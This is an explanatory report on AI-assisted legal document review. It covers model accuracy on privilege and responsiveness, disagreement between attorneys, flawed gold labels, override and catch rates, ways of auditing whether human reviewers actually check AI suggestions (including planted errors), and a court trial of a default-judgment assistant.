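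Even an accurate check of the discarded documents can be too reassuring when few documents are responsive. The conventional review missed more than a third of the responsive documents, yet only about 3% of the documents it rejected were responsive. The figure for aiR was 1%.

### Privilege

Accuracy figures for privilege are harder to find. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested two language models on the *deliberative process privilege*, which lets American government agencies withhold internal discussion that precedes a decision. They used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers. Earlier annotators had labelled 29% of these sentences as deliberative regardless of context.

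| Model and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain question | 55% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, plain question | 71% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning steps and examples of hard cases | 54% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, majority vote | 77% | 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a low-cost commercial model from Google. Qwen3.5 9B is small enough for an agency to run on its own computer, so uncleared documents never leave the building. Depending on how the researchers set it up, it missed either one in five deliberative sentences or three in five. The setup that found the most still missed about 260 and wrongly flagged about 870 other sentences. Larooij and Graus accept the false alarms because failing to redact a sensitive passage can do much more harm than proposing an unnecessary redaction.

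These results don't transfer directly to a company's emails, because the models saw single sentences and attorney-client privilege often depends on who wrote to whom. In *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks*, Huffman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attorney-client privilege itself, focusing on how randomness in a model's answers affects the results. They describe language models as performing strongly in this kind of legal search.

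Arnold & Porter says that review software has been less effective at finding privileged documents than responsive ones, and that many lawyers therefore still check documents for privilege one by one. The firm's account of its own 500,000-document review doesn't report precision or recall. An attorney who starts using such a tool may have no published estimate of how many mistakes to expect.

### How often attorneys disagree

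*Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the first study of a language model following written review instructions in a live lawsuit, compared a Relativity prototype built on GPT-4 with the contract attorneys on the case. Both were scored against senior attorneys' labels for 547 documents. GPT-4 had a recall of 96% and a precision of 60%. The contract attorneys had a precision of 91% but a recall of 55%, so they missed nearly half of the documents the senior attorneys considered responsive.

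Omrani and colleagues, most of whom worked for Relativity or its research partner Redgrave Data, point out that not every team of contract attorneys has such low recall, and that later quality checks in the case could correct omissions. The senior attorneys could also see both the model's and the contract attorneys' answers while they decided. When the two disagreed, the senior attorneys sided with each about half the time.

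Researchers usually measure disagreement between reviewers by *overlap*, which is the number of documents both reviewers mark responsive divided by the number at least one marks responsive. If two attorneys each mark 100 documents responsive and have 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. An overlap of 1 means they marked the same documents.

The finding that lawyers' overlap is low goes back to Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot, who in 2010 compared an original document review for a Department of Justice merger investigation with the work of two new teams. William Webber and colleagues compared retired analysts in 2012. Cormack and Grossman set these results beside the opioid study and their own earlier work with a state archivist, who judged the same records twice:

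| Who judged the documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original merger review and new team A | 0.163 |
| Original merger review and new team B | 0.158 |
| Retired analysts, two comparisons | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| Expert and contract lawyers, opioid documents | 0.322 |
| Archivist and himself at a later date | 0.602 to 0.806 |

Even the highest overlap between different people is low. If two reviewers mark the same number of documents and their overlap is 0.35, each has found only about 52% of what the other found. The archivist also disagreed with himself, which suggests that differing views of the law explain only part of the disagreement between reviewers.

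In the opioid study, aiR matched the expert's decisions more closely than the contract lawyers did when only its firmer predictions were counted. Its overlap with the expert was 0.421 on that basis, and 0.275 under the looser reading that produced the 88% recall.

Simple agreement rates can hide frequent disagreement about which documents are responsive. The expert and the contract lawyers gave the same answer on about 90% of the 1,000 sampled opioid documents, mostly because the large majority were irrelevant and both rejected them. They agreed on only about 48 of the roughly 149 documents that at least one of them marked responsive.

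### When the gold label is wrong

If the gold label is one attorney's decision, a study will record some of her mistakes as the model's. Suppose two attorneys separately label 1,000 emails "privileged" or "not privileged" and agree on 850 of them, or 85%. Assume that each email has a right answer, that the attorneys are equally accurate, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability q,

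q² + (1 − q)² = 0.85

This gives q = 0.918. Each attorney is right on about 918 emails and wrong on 82.

Now suppose that a model labels 950 of the emails correctly, and that a researcher scores it against one of these attorneys. If the model's mistakes are also unrelated to hers, the results look like this:

| | Attorney right | Attorney wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 872 | 78 |
| Model wrong | 46 | 4 |

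The researcher sees 124 disagreements and reports that the model is 87.6% accurate, although its real accuracy is 95%. The attorney is wrong in 78 of those 124 cases. The four emails that both the attorney and the model got wrong count as correct.

As models improve, the attorney's mistakes make up a larger share of the models' apparent errors. A model that is actually 99% accurate would score only 91% when graded against this attorney, and about nine in ten of its apparent errors would be her mistakes. A perfect model would score 91.8%.

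A wrong gold label can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the attorney and the model both mark Dana Ruiz's email "not privileged" because neither has the information that Tom Okafor is a lawyer. The study then counts the model's answer as correct. If all 50 of the model's mistakes fell among the attorney's 82, its measured accuracy would be 96.8%, higher than its true accuracy.

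Disagreement between attorneys lowers measured precision and recall more than accuracy when the label is rare. Suppose each attorney marks 100 of the 1,000 emails privileged, and they again agree on 850. Of the 150 they disagree on, each marked 75 that the other did not, so they both marked only 25 emails. A model that copied the first attorney's work exactly would have 25% precision and 25% recall when scored against the second's.

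In the Redgrave studies' first trial batch for the subpoena matter, the tool and the original attorneys disagreed on six documents, and the lawyers who reviewed the conflicts sided with the tool on five. In the next batch, they sided with it on four of ten. When the team later tested legal issues, 380 documents had at least one conflict. The reviewing lawyers sided entirely with the tool on 44% of these, entirely with the original attorneys on 33%, and partly with each on the rest.

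In the opioid study, the expert reviewed again 151 documents that the tool had flagged but he had marked non-responsive. This time he could see the tool's reasons and quotes. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved six more to borderline. By his revised labels, he had originally missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Counting those ten as responsive would raise the tool's precision from about 29% to 33%, although its answers had not changed.

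Cameron points out that nobody asked the expert to reconsider the documents he had marked responsive, so the exercise could reveal his omissions but not his false alarms. No other expert judged whether the tool's reasons had corrected him or merely persuaded him. His ten changes show that the gold label was unstable, but not that the new labels were better.

Other studies use the original human labels without rechecking them. HaystackID (2025), a company that sells document-review services, tested AI review on about 30,000 documents and treated its own earlier human review as correct, while acknowledging that human review is imperfect. A test like this measures how well the model reproduces the earlier reviewers' decisions, so when they were wrong and the model is right, the model's answer is counted as an error.

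Another article in the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy recommends checking a sample in two stages. Qualified reviewers first label it without knowing the original answers. They then look at the documents where their labels differ from those answers, may change their minds, and log every change. The log shows how much the final score depends on the second look. But the reviewers don't reconsider documents on which their first answer matched the original, so any mistakes they share with it remain.

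Some documents may also have no single right answer. Cormack and Grossman stress that two reviewers can reasonably disagree, and they may do so over whether an email shows "reckless disregard" of a federal rule. Whether a creditor sued within four years of the last payment, or whether a deed bars buyers by race, is usually much easier to settle, so researchers can measure catch rates more reliably for those labels. In a responsiveness review, an override that a study counts as a mistake may be a sound decision that the person who assigned the gold label would not have made.

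## How can one tell real checking from simple acceptance?

The figure a legal team can most easily get from its software is the *override rate*, the share of all suggestions that attorneys change. An attorney who reads every document closely can have the same override rate as one who overrides suggestions more or less at random. Because the rate reflects the model's accuracy as well as the attorneys' care, the team also needs the *catch rate*, the share of wrong suggestions that attorneys override, and the *false override rate*, the share of correct suggestions that they override. Williams argues that the review duties in New York's court rules and bar guidance amount to much the same two measurements, how often lawyers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

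### Why the override rate settles nothing

Suppose a model labels 1,000 emails "privileged" or "not privileged" and gets 80 of them wrong, so its accuracy is 92%. Three attorneys each review the full set:

| Attorney | Wrong suggestions corrected | Correct suggestions overturned | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the 80 errors | 80 | 0 | 8% | 100% |
| Overrides 80 emails at random | about 6 | about 74 | 8% | 85.3% |
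| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 92% |

The perfect attorney and the random one have the same override rate, but the random one ends up less accurate than the attorney who accepts everything. An attorney with very bad luck or judgment could use all 80 overrides on correct suggestions and finish at 84% accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, for a given model accuracy, a single override rate is usually compatible with a wide range of final accuracies.

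When there are only two possible labels, the final accuracy is

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

where a is the model's accuracy, f is the false override rate and c is the catch rate. The term a(1 − f) covers the correct suggestions that the attorney left alone, and (1 − a)c covers the wrong ones that she corrected. The random attorney is as likely to override a correct suggestion as a wrong one, so f and c are both 0.08, and her final accuracy is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 85.3%.

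If she never overrides, the final accuracy is simply a. Overriding therefore helps only if a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c is greater than a, which simplifies to

(1 − a)c > af

An attorney's overrides improve the set only if she corrects more suggestions than she spoils. With a 92% accurate model, the share of errors she corrects must be more than 11.5 times the share of correct suggestions she overturns. If she catches half of the 80 errors in a set of 1,000 emails, she still makes the set worse if she overturns more than 40 of the 920 correct suggestions, or about 4.3%. With a 99% accurate model the required ratio rises to 99, so attorneys have to be much more selective in their overrides as models improve.

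The condition changes if errors differ in seriousness. If correcting a wrong suggestion does k times as much good as overturning a correct one does harm, overriding helps when k(1 − a)c > af. With k = 10, the required ratio of c to f falls from 11.5 to 1.15, so a cautious attorney who overrides freely may be helping the client. The formula also counts every change to a wrong label as a correction. With three or more labels, an attorney can replace one wrong label with another, so c should count only overrides that end on the correct label.

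The override rate is more useful once the team knows how often the model is wrong. If 80 suggestions are wrong and the attorney overrides 20, her catch rate can't be higher than 25%. If she overrides more than 160 emails, at most 80 of those overrides can be right, so she must leave the set less accurate than the model did. Between these extremes, the same override rate could come from good or bad checking.

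Final accuracy alone can mislead in the same way. An attorney who corrects 40 errors and spoils 40 correct suggestions finishes at 92%, the same as one who accepts every suggestion without looking. The three figures together, however, are enough to show how many overrides were right. Suppose the attorney overrides 50 emails and accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, a net gain of 20 emails. Her right overrides minus her wrong ones must equal 20, and the two together must equal 50, so 35 were right and 15 were wrong. Her catch rate is 35/80, or 44%. Schoeffer and colleagues offer a free tool that does this calculation. Measuring accuracy is the hard part, because somebody has to establish the correct labels.

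### Overturn rates in e-discovery

Document-review teams already do second reviews and measure *overturns* in them. An overturn is a second reviewer's change to the first reviewer's decision, not to the model's suggestion. EDRM (2010), a guide from an organisation that publishes standards for electronic discovery, describes second-level review of all the documents, a percentage of them, or a statistically valid sample.

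DISCO's *Leveraging the Quality Control Feature*, a manual page from a company that sells review software, describes the usual procedure. The team chooses a set of documents and the kinds of decision to check, such as tags or redactions. The software draws a sample, sized by default for 95% confidence, and presents it in random order to a second reviewer. It records an overturn whenever that reviewer changes a decision, and the team can then project the results onto the whole collection. The page does not give an acceptable overturn rate.

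Practitioners use the results mainly to correct the review process while it is under way. One provider, writing in LexBlog's *Statistical sampling in electronic discovery and other legal document reviews* (2019), monitors error and overturn rates to adjust its workflow and retrain reviewers. Reveal's *How to effectively QC check your discovery productions* recommends recording overturns by reviewer and expanding the checks if, for example, one person keeps mistagging privileged documents.

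These are sensible ways to find a weak reviewer, but an overturn rate is ambiguous in the same way as an override rate. DISCO describes a senior reviewer sampling documents that are already tagged and checking whether the decisions fit the review protocol, so she sees the answer before giving her own. If the first attorney accepted a wrong "not privileged" label and the senior reviewer lets it stand, the team records the decision as accurate, even though both may simply have accepted the model's label. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight either, and that organisations need to read individual cases alongside the numbers.

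*Responsible AI in e-Discovery*, a post on Relativity's blog by Gold, a manager at the consulting firm BDO, tells attorneys to question overturn rates and to record how often people agreed with the AI and who accepted its outputs. Courts have given little guidance on what these figures should be. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, finds that federal courts rarely address in general terms what counts as successful discovery. It cites a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required the parties to disclose recall but set no target for it. Even a recall target would not show how well attorneys had checked the model.

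### What the attorney would have decided alone

An attorney who catches few of the model's errors may be relying on it too much, or she may be unable to classify those documents correctly on her own. Telling these apart requires knowing what she would have decided without the model's suggestions.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this by asking people to decide twice. Each person decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. That leaves four outcomes. The counts below come from an invented attorney who reviews the same 1,000 emails in this way:

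| Her first answer | Suggestion | Final answer | Outcome | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows suggestion | Correct AI reliance | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | Under-reliance | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | Correct self-reliance | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | Follows suggestion | Over-reliance | 15 |

On the remaining 850 emails she and the model agreed from the start. Both were right on 820 and both were wrong on 30.

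*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which she followed the suggestion when she was wrong at first and the suggestion was right. Here it is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her answer when she was right at first and the suggestion was wrong. Here it is 35/(35 + 15), or 70%. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal because some AI errors have no pattern that a person could recognise.

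Her catch rate is again 35/80, or 44%. Over-reliance explains only 15 of the 45 wrong suggestions she missed, because she would have got the other 30 wrong by herself, so the low rate is mostly not a sign of careless acceptance. Warnings about automation bias might help with the 15, but the rest require other remedies, such as better training in privilege law or access to the company's staff directory.

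Simpler measures would hide this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists two common ones alongside those of Schemmer and colleagues. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the AI, here 92.5%. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their answer to match the AI. Her switch fraction is 75/150, or 50%, which combines 60 good changes with 15 bad ones.

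Schemmer and colleagues also propose a strict definition of appropriate reliance, under which the person and the AI together must be more accurate than either alone. The suggestions raise the invented attorney's accuracy from 87% to 91.5%, but her reliance still doesn't meet this definition because the model alone scores 92%.

In the researchers' own experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%, meaning they were more prone to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. However, the researchers had selected the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, and a legal team would be unlikely to use a model with that error rate.

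Few studies have used such measures with professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. The review excluded several other studies because they measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

Deciding twice also changes the work, adding a decision for every item in a document review. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't begin with an independent human judgment, and that people may cling to their first answer. A method that takes less work is to hide the suggestions from some attorneys, chosen at random, and give the same documents with suggestions to others. If attorneys without suggestions get 50 of the 80 difficult emails right, and those who see the wrong suggestions get 35 right, the suggestions reduced the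 number of correct answers by about 15. This comparison gives a group average, so it can't identify the emails on which a particular attorney gave way to the suggestions.

Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that institutions periodically test their staff's decisions without the automated system. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU bodies and does not bind law firms, but much of it would suit a legal team auditing its own reviewers.

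### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another attorney labels the documents without seeing the model's suggestions or the first attorney's decisions. A well-known American example is the 2018 order on search methods in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. *TAR protocol rules the roost in re Broiler Chicken*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reports that the protocol mixes 500 documents that reviewers had marked responsive, 500 they had marked non-responsive and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed because the software had set them aside. An expert on the case labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The producing party then gives the results to the other side and to a court-appointed special master.

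That protocol tests whether a party has found enough of the responsive documents. To test how attorneys handle suggestions, a team would sample the documents the attorneys reviewed and include plenty of accepted suggestions, since these contain the errors the attorneys missed. In *Human review*, the British data protection regulator (the ICO) recommends keeping a log of overrides. Such a log is useful for studying the reasons attorneys gave, but it omits any attorney who accepts every suggestion.

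Blind review can find wrong labels that an attorney accepted, and it removes the pressure on the second reviewer to agree. Its weakness is that lawyers often disagree with one another. *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011) reports that seven review teams labelled the same 28,000 documents and all seven agreed on only 43% of them.

Errors in the blind reviewer's labels can make a measured catch rate much too low. Suppose the first attorney catches all 80 wrong suggestions among the 1,000 emails and makes no mistakes. The blind reviewer is right 92% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. She will correctly reject about 74 of the 80 wrong suggestions, but she will also reject about 74 of the 920 correct ones. If the team treats her labels as the truth, it will count about 148 wrong suggestions, of which the first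 attorney overrode only 74, and will measure that attorney's catch rate as 50% instead of 100%.

A third attorney can fix most of this by settling the disagreements, ideally without knowing which label came from the model. In the example, she would read about 148 emails instead of the original 1,000. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person, with a documented way to break ties. This will still miss errors that everyone shares, as could happen with Dana Ruiz's email.

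### How many documents an audit needs

For a catch rate c measured on n wrong suggestions, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

The margin is widest when c is 0.5, so a team that doesn't know the catch rate in advance should plan for that value. Setting the margin to 10 percentage points gives n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.10², or about 96. EDRM's *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb, one divided by the square of the margin, which yields 100.

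The 96 are wrong suggestions, however, and the team doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong. It has to check a random sample large enough to contain them:

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Documents needed for about 96 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1,200 |
| 5% | 1,920 |
| 1% | 9,600 |

The contract lawyers in the opioid study reviewed 30 to 40 documents an hour. At that pace, checking 9,600 documents would take 240 to 320 hours and produce one estimate for the whole team. A separate estimate for each of ten attorneys would take about ten times as much work, and narrowing the margin of error to five points would take four times as much. Finding out whether attorneys are checking the model also takes more work as the model improves.

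Routine sampling falls well short of this. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. In a review of 5,000 documents with a 1% error rate, that sample would contain about five wrong suggestions, too few to estimate reliably what share of errors attorneys catch.

Small samples can still expose blanket acceptance. An attorney who catches half of all wrong suggestions on average would miss ten out of ten only about once in a thousand tries, so ten misses in a row are strong evidence of a problem. If she catches seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from roughly 35% to 93%, which fits either a mediocre reviewer or an excellent one.

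### Planted errors

A team can put known mistakes in the review queue instead of searching thousands of documents for the model's own mistakes. Someone outside the review team takes a document whose label several attorneys have already settled, replaces the model's suggestion with a wrong one, and supplies a plausible reason for it. Reviewers then see the document among their ordinary work. With 96 such documents, the team can estimate the catch rate for planted errors to within about ten percentage points.

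Regulators have begun to recommend tests of this kind. The EDPS calls them "anomaly injections" in its checklist and advises recording how accurately and quickly people respond. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that human review is meaningful. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a checklist can establish that reviewers received training and have a stop button, but only a test can establish whether they detect wrong outputs and override them.

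The catch rate depends on how obvious the planted errors are. If the team marks an obvious letter of legal advice "not privileged", almost any attorney will notice, and the catch rate will be higher than it would be for emails like Ruiz's. The best errors to plant are the model's own past mistakes, found in earlier audits. The team also needs to include some suggestions known to be correct, because an attorney who overrides everything would catch every planted error.

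Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding 96 errors to a queue of 9,600 documents with a 1% error rate roughly doubles the number of mistakes they meet. The EDPS lists the technique as a way to maintain attention as well as a source of measurements. Greater alertness is good for the review, but the measured rate may not apply to a team that never runs such tests.

The most common practical objection to testing human oversight is the effort involved. Langer and colleagues point out that good tests require expertise in experimental methods, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that a team may have to repeat the tests whenever the software or the staff change. Attorneys also have to agree on the correct labels first. But reviewing 96 planted items takes about three hours at the pace above, compared with at least 240 hours for the random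 sample. A team can also reuse the same items with new reviewers until people start to recognise them.

The tests' effect on trust is harder to estimate. Attorneys who discover a planted false suggestion may feel that their employer has set a trap, or may start to doubt correct suggestions. A team can reduce resentment by announcing that tests will take place without revealing which items are false, and by using the results to improve screens, workloads and training instead of punishing individuals. The EDPS checklist similarly calls for an analysis of the causes of failures in general and "not scapegoating". To check whether the tests make attorneys overly suspicious, the team can compare the false override rate before and after testing begins.

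The most serious danger is that a planted error stays in a real file. If an attorney accepts a planted "not privileged" label on a privileged email, the software may release the email to the other side. The EDPS recommends planting errors only where this won't harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. In a privilege review, the safest way to do this is to use a copy of the queue, or documents from a closed case, with no connection to the set that will be produced. Attorneys may realise that it is an exercise and read more carefully, so the test may somewhat overstate how well they normally check, but that is better than an accidental disclosure.

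If a team plants errors in live work, the software should store the true label separately and restore it whatever the attorney clicks. It should also block the release of a batch until someone has accounted for every planted item. Planting only false "privileged" labels on ordinary emails would be less dangerous, but it wouldn't test whether attorneys catch the more harmful mistake, a privileged email labeled "not privileged." The team also has to remove planted items from any data it uses to retrain the model, or the model may learn from the false labels.

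### Review times and source logs

Software can easily record how long an attorney spends on each item, and no one has to know the correct label. A very short time can show that the attorney didn't read the document, as when she accepts the label on a ten-page contract after four seconds. She may still have read the quoted clause, which could be enough for a simple label.

Long review times prove much less than short ones. The attorney may have left the document open while answering the telephone, or spent two minutes reading the model's explanation without looking at the evidence. Averages hide the most important pattern, because an attorney who spends ten minutes on each of six hard emails and two seconds on each of the other 94 averages about 38 seconds. The team should examine the time spent on each item and compare documents of similar length and difficulty.

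A reviewer's speed is therefore more useful for deciding which work to check than for judging its quality. The patent application *Quality Control Calculator For Document Review*, for example, describes software that combines quality measures with the reviewer's speed and the difficulty of the documents, then recommends how precisely to sample the next batch. A sudden rise in speed would not prove that a reviewer was careless, but it could lead the team to check more of that person's decisions.

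A log of the sources an attorney opened is more direct evidence of checking. In a system like the Los Angeles court's assistant, where each quote links to the original page, the software could record whether the attorney followed the link. If the fact that would have changed the label was only on that page, and she never opened the page or saw it elsewhere, she can't have checked that fact. A record that she opened the page doesn't show that she read the right line or understood it. Where the screen shows the full document automatically, there is no click to record.

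*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some support for tracking the use of sources separately from the use of explanations. Participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. The associations were fairly small, and they don't show whether reading the evidence makes people more independent or whether independent people read more evidence.

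Clicks become much weaker evidence of checking once attorneys know that managers are counting them, since opening and closing a page takes a second. A team could instead use the log to choose which accepted suggestions to send to blind review, starting with those where the attorney never opened the source. It should add a random sample of the rest, because an attorney can open every page and still accept the wrong label.

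## What happened when people reviewed legal cases with and without AI suggestions?

In law, the trial of the Los Angeles court's Default Assistant comes closest to measuring how often reviewers catch a model's errors. Worledge and colleagues gave real debt cases to law students, showed only some of them the assistant's suggestions, and scored everyone against gold labels. They also checked the court's own decisions against those labels.

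### What the court missed without AI

The team audited 188 debt cases, filed in 2023 and 2024, in which the court had granted default judgment. About 4% had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed after the four-year limit. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. The court sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. At that volume, a 4% rate would mean the court grants more than a thousand judgments a year that it should refuse.

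The court seems to refuse very few requests. About half of the audited cases came from a random sample of requests, which could have included refusals. The court had granted every request in that sample, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

The audit's results depend on the accuracy of its labels. For each case, three law students working as research assistants independently applied written guidelines, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority answer became the gold label. Agreement between annotators ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the requirement. These figures slightly overstate the labels' reliability because most cases had no defect. On the balance owed when the original creditor wrote off the debt, agreement was 92%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A court attorney could reasonably dispute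 some of the defects, and the most serious group contains only about eight cases.

### The trial

The 66 law students first attended an 80-minute in-person training session that a research attorney from the court helped design. It covered the legal requirements and included practice cases and audience questions. The team then randomly assigned the students to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups used a website with the case files, a checklist of the seven requirements and a ten-minute countdown, but only one group's site showed the assistant's suggestions and quotes.

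Each student had 12 randomly chosen cases to review. That could have produced 792 reviews, but the analysis covers 204 in each group, and Worledge and colleagues don't explain the difference. Each case had seven requirements, so each group's reviews contain 1,428 decisions.

Students with the assistant were right on 93.6% of requirements, compared with 88.3% for students without it. They also took 25.9% less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Both differences are much larger than chance would plausibly produce. The students' confidence in their own answers rose by only 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance.

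| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance at write-off | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
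| Request consistent with complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains for the first three requirements are statistically significant, and those for the other four are not. For the first three, a reviewer has to search many pages for a date, amount or address, and checking one the assistant has already found is quicker than finding it. The contract or statement that proves the debtor's agreement is usually in one place, so the assistant saved little searching.

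### Missed defects and false alarms

Accuracy gives equal weight to missed defects, which harm debtors, and false alarms, which harm creditors. The precision and recall figures that Worledge and colleagues publish are detailed enough to work out how many errors of each kind the students made:

| Requirement | Real defects | Missed, alone | Missed, with assistant | False alarms, alone | False alarms, with assistant |
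|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request consistent with complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance at write-off | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **89** | **22** | **14** | **145** | **77** |

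Students with the assistant made 76 fewer errors than students working alone, and false alarms accounted for 68 of that difference. Students working alone rejected 212 requirements, two-thirds of them wrongly. The assistant therefore mainly kept students from rejecting valid claims, which helps creditors more than debtors.

Debtors gained most on the requirement that the creditor's final request not exceed its original complaint. Students with the assistant noticed 17 of the 18 instances where it did, compared with 11 for students alone, but they also raised five more false alarms, so accuracy hardly changed. On the debtor's address, recall fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one case.

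The trial provides little evidence about the most serious defects, because only 11 of the 204 reviews involved a case that the court should have refused outright. Students working without the assistant rejected eight of these, and students working with it rejected nine.

Defects were also so rare that overall accuracy was a poor measure of performance. A reviewer who marked every requirement "satisfied" would have been right 93.8% of the time, slightly more often than the students who used the assistant, but would have missed all 89 defects.

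### The assistant's wrong suggestions

By the same arithmetic, the assistant gave the wrong answer on 106 of the 1,428 requirements, or 7.4%. The students who saw its suggestions finished with 91 errors, so their overrides must have fixed 15 more errors than they introduced.

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's 106 mistakes, which means at least 54. Because the net gain was only 15, they must also have overturned at least 39 correct suggestions. Their false override rate was therefore between 3% and 7%. They overrode between 6.5% and 14% of all suggestions, so they were clearly not approving everything.

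At least 39 of the 91 remaining errors came from students who rejected a correct suggestion, and a warning about automation bias would not have prevented any of these. At this level of accuracy, overriding helps only if the share of wrong suggestions that students correct is more than about 12.5 times the share of correct suggestions they reject. The students narrowly exceeded that ratio.

The team estimated over-reliance by looking for wrong suggestions that a student accepted even though an unaided student got the same requirement right. They found only a few for each requirement, but these cases recurred across requirements. Correct suggestions that helped a student avoid a likely mistake were more common, which is why the group with the assistant did better overall.

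This comparison is between different students, so the one who accepted a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone, and the unaided one might have been more careful or luckier. Having each student decide twice, as Schemmer and colleagues do, would separate these possibilities.

### Would court attorneys do as well?

The rule that marked unanswered requirements "satisfied" when time ran out may have affected the catch rate. If the assistant had wrongly suggested "not satisfied" for one of them, the automatic answer would count as a caught mistake even though nobody had checked the requirement. If the case had a real defect, the automatic answer would count as a miss. Worledge and colleagues don't report how many answers came from the timer. At the average pace, students alone needed just under six minutes for the seven requirements and students with the assistant needed just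 over four, so they probably finished most cases in time.

The small number of defects also makes some results unstable. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, covered 217 reviews per group, and recall on the write-off balance fell from 82% to 76% when students had the assistant. In the July 2026 version, with 204 reviews per group, recall rose from 79% to 86%. Overall accuracy rose by a similar amount in both versions, 4.9 and 5.3 points. The finding that the assistant improves overall accuracy is therefore much firmer than any claim about whether it helps people find a particular kind of defect.

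Court staff differ from the students in ways that could change the result in either direction. The students had never done this work, whereas staff often have months of practice and feedback from judges. An experienced attorney may recognise a wrong suggestion faster, or may dismiss a correct one because the creditor's paperwork looks familiar. The students also had a checklist that the court doesn't normally use, which may improve accuracy by itself.

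Time is probably the most important difference. Court attorneys average four minutes a case, so even with the assistant, the students spent almost twice as long on each requirement as the attorneys can. Worledge and colleagues expect that a shorter limit could increase the assistant's benefit, because unaided reviewers would miss more defects. But attorneys in a hurry also have less time to open the page and notice when the evidence the assistant found is wrong. The trial didn't test whether reviewers would still catch most of the assistant's mistakes at the attorneys' pace.

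A four-hour session also could not reveal habits that develop over weeks. A student who sees six or seven wrong suggestions in an evening has a reason to stay alert, but an attorney who has used the assistant for months may have learned which requirements it gets wrong, or may have stopped checking its suggestions. The year-long study that the team is planning with the court could show which of these happens.

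The team also tested the assistant by itself for bias by replacing the defendants' names in 155 cases with names suggesting different races and genders. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This test does not show whether reviewers would be equally consistent when deciding which suggestions to override.

### Other experiments in law

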